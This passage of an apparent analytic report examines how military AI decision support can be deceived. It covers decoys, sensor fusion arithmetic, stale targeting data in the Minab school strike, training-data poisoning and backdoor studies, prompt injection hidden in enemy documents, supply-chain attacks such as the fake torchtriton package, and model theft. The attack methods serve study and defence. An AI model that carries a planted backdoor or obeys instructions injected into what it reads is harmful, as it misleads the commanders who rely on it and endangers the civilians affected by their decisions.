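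A false signal can be even cheaper than a mannequin. On 5 January 2025, Maurin's unit did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk that its men were supposed to occupy the next day. Knowing that Russian forces were listening to the unit's radio, Maurin pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, along with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner, and the unit learned that Russian troops held the position.

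The call deceived people, but Maurin argues that armies should also aim deception at the software that detects and classifies targets. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", an admission that is more useful because he has a commercial interest in the idea. None of these accounts from Ukraine attributes a mistake to recognition software, so the claim that decoys fool AI in combat is still an inference. It is plausible for decoys that fool trained people.

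Zhang and colleagues tested a program that identifies speakers, using recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin. It named the right speaker 82% of the time. A computed adversarial disturbance lowered this to 70%, but ordinary static lowered it to 56% and a reduced sampling rate to 32%, and neither of these cruder changes required knowledge of the model. The comparison is a little unfair, because the computed attack was designed to fool transcription instead. Generative AI can also invent whole messages, and Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) lists fake text, fake audio and "ghost" electronic signatures among the technology's uses for deception.

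### RAND's simulated radar reflectors

RAND also tested whether simple reflectors could confuse a model that reads radar images. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a detailed picture, even at night. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send the radar signal back to its source. A reflector only a foot (30 centimetres) wide can return as strong an echo as an object of 500 square metres.

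The team trained a model to find vehicles in radar images and tell ten types apart. They measured its performance by mean average precision, a score from 0% to 100% for how accurately the model locates and identifies vehicles. They then added simulated reflections to the images.

| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
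| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

This test was about hiding, but the results from random placement are also relevant to decoys. Bright spots away from the vehicles had no measurable effect, so the model apparently did not mistake them for vehicles. A bare reflector is probably a poor imitation of a tank when the radar produces a detailed picture. The lens on a Gerbera can deceive an air-defence radar more easily if the radar registers each drone as little more than a single echo.

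Retraining worked well because the team knew exactly what the reflections looked like and where they were. An enemy could change their size or position. The team also did not test reflectors large enough to cover a vehicle completely. In the field, someone must confirm which objects are fake before the software can learn from them. Until then, a defender may do better to check the same object with another kind of sensor.

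### Ten launchers and forty decoys

Sensor fusion means combining evidence from several kinds of sensor into one judgment. Suppose an area contains 10 real launchers and 40 decoys, and software connected to a daylight camera flags 90% of the launchers and 60% of the decoys as launchers. It raises 9 correct alarms and 24 false ones, so only 27% of its alarms are correct. Most are false despite the high detection rate because decoys outnumber launchers four to one.

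The defender now adds a thermal camera that flags 90% of the launchers but only 20% of the decoys, which are cold. If an alarm requires both cameras to agree, and their errors are independent, the expected numbers are

real launchers: 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1

decoys: 40 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 4.8

The share of alarms that are real rises to 8.1 / 12.9, or 63%, but the combined system misses about two launchers, one more than the daylight camera alone missed.

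Then the enemy heats the decoys, and the thermal camera flags 90% of them as well. False alarms rise to 40 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 21.6, and the share of alarms that are real falls back to 27%. The defender is slightly worse off than before buying the thermal camera, because the alarms are no more reliable and the system still misses the extra launcher.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
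|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera alone | 9 | 24 | 27% |
| Both cameras agree, cold decoys | 8.1 | 4.8 | 63% |
| Both cameras agree, heated decoys | 8.1 | 21.6 | 27% |
| Either camera is enough, cold decoys | 9.9 | 27.2 | 27% |

A commander who has 12 missiles that never miss and fires them at alarms chosen at random would destroy, on average, about three launchers with the daylight camera alone. Using both cameras raises the average to between seven and eight if the decoys are cold, but heating the decoys brings it back to about three.

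The reason is easiest to see in odds. Each time a sensor flags an object,

new odds = old odds × (share of launchers flagged / share of decoys flagged).

The odds that an object is real start at 10 to 40, or 0.25. The daylight camera multiplies them by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The thermal camera multiplies them by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 when the decoys are cold, but leaves them unchanged when the decoys are hot, because 0.9/0.9 = 1. A sensor is useful only if it reacts differently to real objects and decoys. Its performance against empty fields or last year's decoys may be a poor guide to whether it can distinguish real objects from current decoys.

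Combining cameras helps less if the same decoys fool both, as the best-made ones may. The thermal camera flags 8 of the 40 cold decoys. If all 8 are among the 24 that also fool the daylight camera, only 50% of the objects flagged by both cameras are real, instead of the 63% expected if their errors were independent. A defender who tests the cameras separately and multiplies the results would miss this drop, because each camera is as accurate as before.

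### Combining sensors without a simple vote

A majority vote is the simplest way to combine three or more sensors, but it ignores how reliable each one is. Suppose the defender adds a radar that flags 90% of launchers and only 5% of decoys. If both cameras flag a heated dummy and the radar does not, the vote is two to one for a launcher. But the odds that the object is real are 0.25 × 1.5 × 1 × (0.1/0.95), or about 0.04, which is roughly a 4% chance. The radar should therefore outweigh both cameras until the enemy learns to fool it too.

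Zhang and colleagues also warn against simple voting among sensors, citing the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded the record of her earlier movements each time, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. According to the RAND study, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Uber's software apparently did not use a vote, so the crash is better evidence for the study's other recommendation, to keep a continuous record of each object and match new detections to it even when the label changes.

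Such a record can help against decoys because many of them imitate how a target looks at one moment better than how it behaves over a whole day. A launcher that never moves, never receives supplies and leaves no tracks is suspicious. Snake Island Institute reported in September 2025 that drone crews were already checking behaviour and databases as well as several sensors. The institute judged that fully automatic decoy recognition was out of reach at the time, though image models have improved a good deal since.

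However, matching evidence to the wrong object creates a new error. In the case of the damaged tank, the evidence of firing and the tank in the picture were both genuine, but the deception lay in connecting them. Software that assigns each shot to the nearest visible vehicle would make the same mistake even if its sensors worked perfectly, so it should also allow for the possibility that the shot came from something it has not detected.

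When the sensors disagree, the defender can send a drone or a patrol for a closer look, but this takes time and may expose the drone or patrol. The Russian soldiers who heard Maurin's call sensibly checked it against a second source, and doing so gave away their position.

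## Corrupted data and manipulated language models

A decision-support system can mislead a commander even when its sensors work and the enemy uses no decoys, because much of what it shows comes from stored records and from documents that a language model has processed. Some of the records may be years out of date, and an enemy may have written some of the documents.

### Six steps from collection to approval

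Information usually passes through six steps before someone approves a strike. False or stale data can enter at any of them.

| Step | What happens | How bad data gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors, informants and allies supply pictures and reports | The enemy sets up a decoy, or nobody has looked at the site for years |
| Storage | Analysts record what the site is | An intruder changes the record, or a correction goes into a different database |
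| Retrieval | Software finds records that match a question | A planted document matches the question better than the true ones |
| Model | AI labels pictures or summarises text | The model learned from manipulated data, or follows an instruction hidden in the text |
| Ranking | Software sorts targets by importance | A wrong label moves a site up the list |
| Human approval | A person accepts or rejects the target | The screen shows the label without its age or source |

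Errors in the database become harder to notice over time. A site may enter it because one analyst decided from one picture that it was a barracks. Ten years later, the map marks that site with the same symbol as a barracks that a drone filmed this morning.

Attacking retrieval takes little effort because the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model. *PoisonedRAG*, a study cited in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), reported attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. The attacker still has to get those documents into the collection the system searches and guess what its users will ask.

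### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the air campaign against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and some other counts exceed 170. The site had apparently once been military, and US records still listed it as military. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Iran set a trap.

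Officials' explanation to the press changed over the year. Soon after the strike, unnamed officials told the New York Times that AI was an unlikely cause and human error more likely. Gizmodo, which relayed that report, adds that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a target and passed the label to Central Command. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that public information showed a school there and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. But a reviewer who did not compare new pictures with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label.

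According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the US reporting, adds that American analysts noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. It also says that some Central Command staff expected the Maven targeting system to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. O'Connor lists "ignored warnings" among the causes, and the 2019 note may be one of those warnings, though the accounts do not say so.

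A spokesperson for Palantir, which builds Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. A Palantir executive told the BBC, "That's not our role", Dataconomy reported. Both sides may be right about the facts. If Maven did not check the age of records and its users assumed that it did, the age of those records went unchecked.

Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The same week, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had for months put off ordering the usual intelligence review. The Pentagon had still released nothing by 26 November. Outsiders therefore do not know how the old label reached the target list, whether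 a language model ever processed it, or who saw which warning. The charge of over-reliance on AI rests on the word of unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to put part of the blame on software.

Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He added that AI can speed up these errors if it simply copies the way militaries already work.

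### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means placing false or manipulated material in a model's training data. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary tests rarely include the trigger, so the model passes them.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the bigger ones were generally trained on more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary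 text, followed by a trigger and random gibberish.

With 250 documents, models of every size tested learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task.

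Gibberish is very simple to teach, though, and a user would notice it at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a much larger model leak data. The experiments provide even less evidence about military image-recognition models, which learn from labelled pictures instead of web text.

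In the closest follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. When poison made up 0.1% of the text and the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests taken before the clean training, so an acceptance test of general ability would not have revealed the backdoor.

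That attack used about 500,000 documents. When the team used only 2,500, with a rare string of characters as the trigger, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, so the rate per try was between 0.04% and 1.4%. This result comes from a single training run. The 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, compared with 420,000 in Souly's 250 documents. A similar amount of poisoned text therefore made models produce gibberish reliably but made the agent issue a harmful command only very rarely.

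Other experiments show that the number of documents does not always decide the outcome. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to make models favour a chosen country, religion or politician. The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. In *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), success depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Across 36 pairs of models trained at two rates, all 16 successful attacks came from the higher rate. An outside attacker normally can't choose the learning rate.

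### Instructions hidden in enemy text

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in material the model reads. A model that sorts intelligence is especially vulnerable because it has to read text the enemy controls, such as intercepted messages, captured files and social media posts. For example, an enemy who expects a laptop to be captured could load it with documents that contain hidden instructions.

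Measured attack success rates vary widely. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of human-written attacks from a public competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested a wider range of models without added defences, found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average.

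The low figures come from attacks written in advance. *AutoDojo* (2026) criticises this way of testing because a real attacker can adjust the text until it works. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such an attacker from a team of AI agents that tried hidden instructions and shared the results. The attacker reliably fooled even models that had seemed robust, and more capable attacking models did better. The researchers had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use, so the finished product may be harder to fool.

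An enemy cannot watch a classified system's answers and adjust the attack to them, but could rehearse on the commercial version of the same model. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, according to Kane and Chaudhry, so the public and military versions may be close relatives. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try often. If each of 100 different planted texts has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

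1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

A hundred copies of the same text would probably all work or all fail, so filtering out repeats helps the defender only if the original works.

Some defences train the model to distinguish instructions from content, and others scan the text for suspicious passages. A third kind limits what a fooled model can do. *NetInjectBench* (2026) compared several defences for AI agents that manage computer networks, using three small open models.

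| Defence | Unsafe actions under strong attacks |
|---|---|
| A safety instruction in the prompt | 37.8% |
| A second check by a language model | 15.0% |
| A fixed list of permitted tools | 5.0% |
| A program that checks each action for authorisation | None observed |

The fixed list worked partly because it blocked the most dangerous tool for legitimate users too. The authorisation check stopped every attack because none carried a valid authorisation, but an enemy who could forge or steal one might get through. Attacks designed to defeat Progent, a similar outside check, succeeded about 0.5–4.2% of the time in its developers' own tests, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

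These checks are less useful for a model that only summarises. If a hidden instruction makes it leave an enemy unit out of a summary, there is no action for a program to block. Someone would have to compare at least a sample of the summaries with the original reports. Having the model process each enemy document separately also helps, because an instruction in one then cannot change the summary of another.

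### Corrupting data as a strategy

Probasco and Bresnick begin their case for data corruption as a military strategy with the spread of AI decision-support systems. They write that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are all adopting these systems, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* goes further and treats poisoning as something the United States might secretly do to its enemies and should expect them to do in return.

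The strategy depends on reaching the right data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on public websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor text. The chance that a given page carries the poison into the training data is

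0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.13%.

Getting 250 documents in would therefore mean trying about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But some developers have another model rewrite their training text. In the study, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish poison that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Public propaganda may therefore be a more practical way to poison a model than a secret trigger.

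Military image collections are harder to corrupt than public web data because outsiders cannot post to them. An attacker needs an insider, a careless contractor or a way into the network. The one exception is decoys, which can corrupt the data without any such access. If analysts mistake a dummy launcher for a real one and add its picture to the training data, they poison their own model.

The attacker also has trouble telling whether the attack worked. A missile may hit an empty field because of planted data, a bad informant or an honest mistake. The Pentagon took months to investigate the Minab strike even with its own records, and an enemy would have far less information. The timing is uncertain too, because poisoned data posted today affects only models trained later, which may include the attacker's own.

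Degrading a model's general quality would require less precision than planting a backdoor, but probably more poisoned data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that general quality falls as the poisoned share of the data rises, though it studied larger shares than backdoor research uses.

Probasco and Bresnick's argument is therefore most convincing for data that a system reads during operations, such as reports, messages and searchable documents, because an enemy can plant something specific there and may see a reaction within hours. The argument is much weaker for a hidden trigger in one particular military model. An enemy might also gain if staff merely suspect that data is corrupted and respond by checking everything twice.

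### Knowing where data came from and how old it is

A provenance record lists where data came from, when someone observed it and who has changed it since. Such records would help both before and after a mistake. The US military told the monitoring group Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Without that information, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes with and without AI.

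A good source can still be wrong. The label on the Minab school came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, so it would have passed a check of its origin alone. For training data, provenance matters more because inspecting the content may not work. Draganov and colleagues tried eleven defences on their poisoned examples, including a filter model given an exact description of the attack, and none reliably stopped it. They recommend combining provenance records with tests of the trained model, although those tests caught only some of the attacks.

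Once a site's expiry date passes, the software stops offering it as a target until someone has reviewed it again. Suppose a database holds 10,000 sites, 2% of them change use each year, and a review takes two hours per site. About 200 sites would change use each year, and reviewing every site once would take 20,000 hours.

| Review of each site | Outdated records at a typical moment | Work per year |
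|---|---|---|
| Every year | About 100 | 20,000 hours |
| Every five years | About 490 | 4,000 hours |
| None for ten years | About 1,800 by the end | None |

The figures are invented, but the trade-off is real. Even yearly reviews leave some errors, so a force could also recheck each site shortly before striking it. Rechecking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or 100 hours for each member of a 20-person targeting cell. That can't be done in a day, so planners would have to do it in the weeks before a campaign and accept a slower pace for targets found later.

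The date has to be that of the last observation of the site. If it is the date of the last edit, correcting a spelling mistake makes a ten-year-old judgment look new.

Cross-checking might have prevented the Minab strike, because the 2019 note, the satellite pictures and public information all contradicted the label. Cross-checking requires databases that can exchange corrections and sources that are independent of each other, because reports that repeat the same old assessment add no new evidence.

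An enemy can also exploit an automatic rule. If the software removed every site that a public map shows as a school, an enemy could protect a missile depot by editing the map. When the map contradicts the target list, the strike should therefore wait until a person has looked at a recent picture of the site.

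## Cyberattack, model theft and loss of computing or suppliers

An intruder can mislead the users of an AI system by changing the software around the model, without planting a false document or painting a vehicle. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and a force needs other software to use it, most of it ordinary: an operating system, libraries that load the file and do the arithmetic, code that prepares each picture, and a channel for updates. It also needs chips and often an account with a cloud company. Each part may come from a different supplier and has its own flaws and passwords. A force can also lose the whole system without a break-in, for example if a cable breaks, a data centre burns down or a supplier withdraws.

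### Changing a setting instead of computing a pattern

Suppose a detector draws a box around every object the model scores above 50%. An intruder who can edit this threshold might raise it to 99%, and the detector would then stop marking most vehicles, at any distance and from any angle. By comparison, the printed patterns that RAND tested on a Jeep stopped working above about 30 metres. The intruder also doesn't need to know the model's weights or calculate a gradient.

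Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that cyberattacks are often more practical than computed attacks for someone who already has access to the system. An intruder may try to slow the system down, flood it with false alarms or make it less accurate. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, likewise concludes that the most likely risks to military AI come through cyber access, and that older threats, such as software flaws and disloyal insiders, frequently outweigh the new ones.

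Both are expert judgments rather than counts of real attacks, and Smith and Ingram partly rely on the RAND study. Their argument also depends on the attacker having access, and far fewer people can log in to a classified network than can paint a truck.

### Attacks through files, libraries and chips

Smith and Ingram divide the targets into five groups. Nearly all their cases are civilian, but the National Academies report notes that military AI may also use open-source components, usually modified for the mission.

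| Target | Example |
|---|---|
| The model file | In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models |
| Data | A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak data through the documents that guide its answers |
| Software libraries | In late 2022, attackers published a fake component for PyTorch, a popular AI library |
| The run-time environment | Researchers built models that misbehave only after compression |
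| Hardware | With physical access, researchers copied whole models from unencrypted traffic to the graphics chip |

The Hugging Face attacks worked because files in a common format can run code as soon as they are opened. Keras, another AI library, has a safe mode to guard against a similar problem, but Keras still loads files from older versions without that protection. An attacker can therefore bypass the safe mode by disguising a malicious file as an old one.

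The PyTorch attackers got malicious code onto users' computers without having to break into the developers' computers. The test version of PyTorch needed a component called torchtriton, and the attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name to a public index. The installation program gave priority to the public index, so it fetched the malicious package, which collected usernames and files from the user's home folder.

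Engineers compress models for drones because a drone can't carry a data centre's chips. They store each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32, so a model with 13 billion weights takes up 13 gigabytes instead of 52. A force needs to test the exact file it will use, because testing only the full model would miss any behaviour that compression triggers.

### How secure US weapons have been

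In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its first report on the cybersecurity of new weapons. According to Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018), Pentagon testers had routinely found mission-critical flaws in most systems under development between 2012 and 2017, yet officials often believed the weapons were secure. ITPro's *US military weapons systems found to have vulnerabilities* lists poor password management and unencrypted communications among the flaws. The Intercept (2018) reported that GAO thought the known flaws were probably only a fraction of the total because testing was limited. Officials' false confidence came partly from a belief that the weapons were too isolated to attack.

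In a 2021 follow-up, GAO looked at four military services and found that only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on putting cybersecurity requirements into contracts. Suppliers have little reason to build in protection that their contracts do not require.

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, assessed whether 12 systems could survive the threats they would face. It rated six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, and gave cyber vulnerabilities as the main reason for the failures. Over the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 systems (30%) had passed. The rise to 50% could be chance, because only 12 systems were assessed. If the true rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 would pass about 12% of the time.

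DOT&E also ran more than 70 cyber assessments during the year, many of them during exercises. Its red teams, which play the enemy, found it harder to get into networks and stay there. This may mean that defences have improved, but DOT&E also says the red teams need more resources. In nine other tests, teams tried to physically enter secure buildings and found weaknesses at several sites that could enable a cyberattack. Isolation from the internet therefore gives less protection than GAO's interviewees had assumed.

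There is less evidence about AI itself. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E was still developing ways to attack and evaluate AI systems. DOT&E had too little data on the software that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations to judge whether missions could continue under cyberattack.

Future results may be even more limited. In June 2026, GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and broadly DOT&E could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* adds that GAO identified a risk of undocumented shortfalls but no confirmed case.

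### Finding flaws in minutes

AI has made finding and repairing software flaws much faster. The best public measurement comes from a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in which seven teams built automatic systems to search 54 million lines of real software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results of the final and of the semifinal a year earlier.

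| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 real flaws. AI models have become much more capable since then, so systems in late 2026 can probably do at least this well.

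The same search helps an attacker, who needs only one usable flaw and doesn't have to repair anything. DARPA arranged for all seven systems to become open source so that defenders could use them, but attackers can download them too.

Defenders also have to test and install each patch. If this takes 30 days for a fleet of vehicles, using AI to cut the time needed to write the patch from a week to 45 minutes shortens the fleet's exposure by 19%, from 37 days to 30. An attacker who can now find the flaw in a day instead of a month gains far more. Weapons that return to a depot for updates are therefore at a particular disadvantage, while a cloud service that its operator can patch overnight may gain more from AI than its attackers do.

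DOT&E still lists AI-enhanced tools among its red teams' needs. A system that did well in its 2025 tests may therefore not have faced the kind of AI-equipped attacker that is now possible.

### What an attacker can do with a copy

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file or taking the chip from a captured drone. An attacker can also imitate a model by querying it many times and training a substitute on the answers. Model inversion uses a model's responses to reconstruct some of its training data. According to the National Academies report, model inversion works even with limited access and can expose the model's limitations.

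A copy is useful mainly for rehearsal. Suppose an enemy has 20 decoy designs, each with an independent 10% chance of fooling the model. Without a copy, the enemy has to pick one and hope. With a copy, it can try all 20 in private, and the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%.

If the defender then updates the model, and a design that fooled the old version has only a 50% chance of fooling the new one, the figure drops to about 44%. Frequent updates therefore make a stolen model less useful. Checks outside the model, such as a second sensor or a human reviewer, also do this because the enemy cannot use the stolen file to test designs against them.

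Secrecy had less effect in RAND's small experiment, where attackers without a copy of the model still did most of the damage that attackers with one could do. This is because RAND's attackers could compute a change to each digital image, while the builder of a physical decoy has to try out designs.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy the logic of the public models on which military systems depend without breaking in. They can do this through distillation, which means training a cheaper "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Because distillation requires only those answers, it also works on closed commercial models. Elbaum sees it as a major reason the gap between the best US and Chinese models on one public leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%.

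Elbaum's cost example exaggerates the saving, though. He compares the $600 cost of a student model that Stanford researchers built in 2023 with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama model. But the student model, Alpaca, was a version of Llama with extra training, so it depended on the $82,000 already spent.

Elbaum is mainly worried about the United States losing its technical lead. An enemy that only wants to rehearse a deception can use the public model directly, without distilling it. How much this reveals about the military's system depends on what the military has added. A system that just passes documents to a standard model probably responds much as the public model does, but one with its own data, instructions and outside checks may respond quite differently.

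He suggests that the Pentagon get exclusive use of new models before their public release, then adapt them with fresh data from the field. Exclusive use would delay an enemy's rehearsals, but it would also delay the outside researchers who find many of a model's faults. Adapting the model makes the public version a less accurate guide to the military one without delaying those researchers.

### Cut links and damaged data centres

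A user whose model runs in a distant data centre loses access to it when the connection fails. An enemy could jam a satellite link, cut a cable or attack the data centre, which is large, can't move and needs constant electricity and cooling.

DOT&E warns that shared cloud services have concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on the same infrastructure. This concentration is easy to overlook because sharing can improve average reliability. If ten missions each run on their own server, with a 2% chance of failure on any day, a mission fails every five days on average, but all ten almost never fail together. If they all move to one professional data centre with a 0.5% daily chance of failure, the average mission loses only a quarter as much time, but all ten stop at once about every 200 days.

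A peacetime manager would probably choose the shared data centre. In war, the 0.5% figure no longer applies, because an enemy who knows that ten missions depend on one building has a strong reason to attack it. Even partial damage could be serious, since the Pentagon's AI chief was already worried about the supply of computing power during the Iran campaign, when all of it was presumably working.

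### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US military also had to plan for losing a supplier. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven in the opening strikes on Iran. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. The company refused on 26 February, two days before the air campaign began. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within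 180 days, by 2 September.

In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the first designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic denied endangering American lives and said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

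Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise defence contractors to consider dropping the company's products entirely.

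The judges described a shutdown as something that could happen, not something that had. A contract restriction doesn't by itself stop software in the middle of an operation; the supplier has to cut off access or the model has to refuse the task. Keeping a copy of the model on the military's own computers would protect against a cutoff but not a refusal, because the copy would refuse too. The customer ultimately ordered the removal, so a force should also plan for its own government deciding to drop a supplier.

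On 1 May, the Pentagon increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This makes it much less likely that a single dispute will leave the military without a model. It also gives an attacker more suppliers to target. If each has a 2% chance per year of letting an intruder in, the chance that at least one of the eight does so is

1 − 0.98^8 = 15%.

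Having eight suppliers helps only if users can switch between them. Each model needs testing with the military's own data and tools, and Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match. If each company releases four major models a year, evaluators must test 32 a year. At 30 days each, they would be testing two or three at any time. A substitute may also fail where the original did, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes.

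### Four protections and their costs

Several fairly ordinary measures limit these failures, and each has a weakness.

| Measure | What it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Spread of a break-in to other systems | Slower exchange of data |
| Signed updates | Fake software from an impostor | Attacks on the supplier itself |
| Offline copies | Loss of a supplier or main site | Outdated software and legal bans |
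| Local computing | Cut links and damaged data centres | Smaller models, and more copies to steal |

Segmentation divides a network into parts and checks traffic between them, so an intruder who gets into the office email can't go straight on to the targeting software. The National Academies report calls limiting an attacker's access the first line of defence. A stricter version, zero trust, checks every user and device at each request, even inside the network. After 49 assessments in the 2022 fiscal year, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* concluded that even partial use of zero trust helps protect missions if the defenders are well trained.

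Separate systems can also delay corrections, as reportedly happened with the 2019 note about the school site in Minab. Segmented systems should therefore have a narrow, monitored path for corrections.

A digital signature is a code that shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. An installation program that accepted only packages signed by PyTorch's developers would have rejected the fake torchtriton. But a signature doesn't help if an attacker takes over the supplier's production process. Researchers found weaknesses in the system that builds TensorFlow, another major library, that could have let an attacker issue malicious official releases. Smith and Ingram therefore also recommend testing models in an isolated environment before use. This catches some faults but not a backdoor with an unknown trigger. A large quantum computer could forge today's signatures, so they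 will eventually need new encryption standards.

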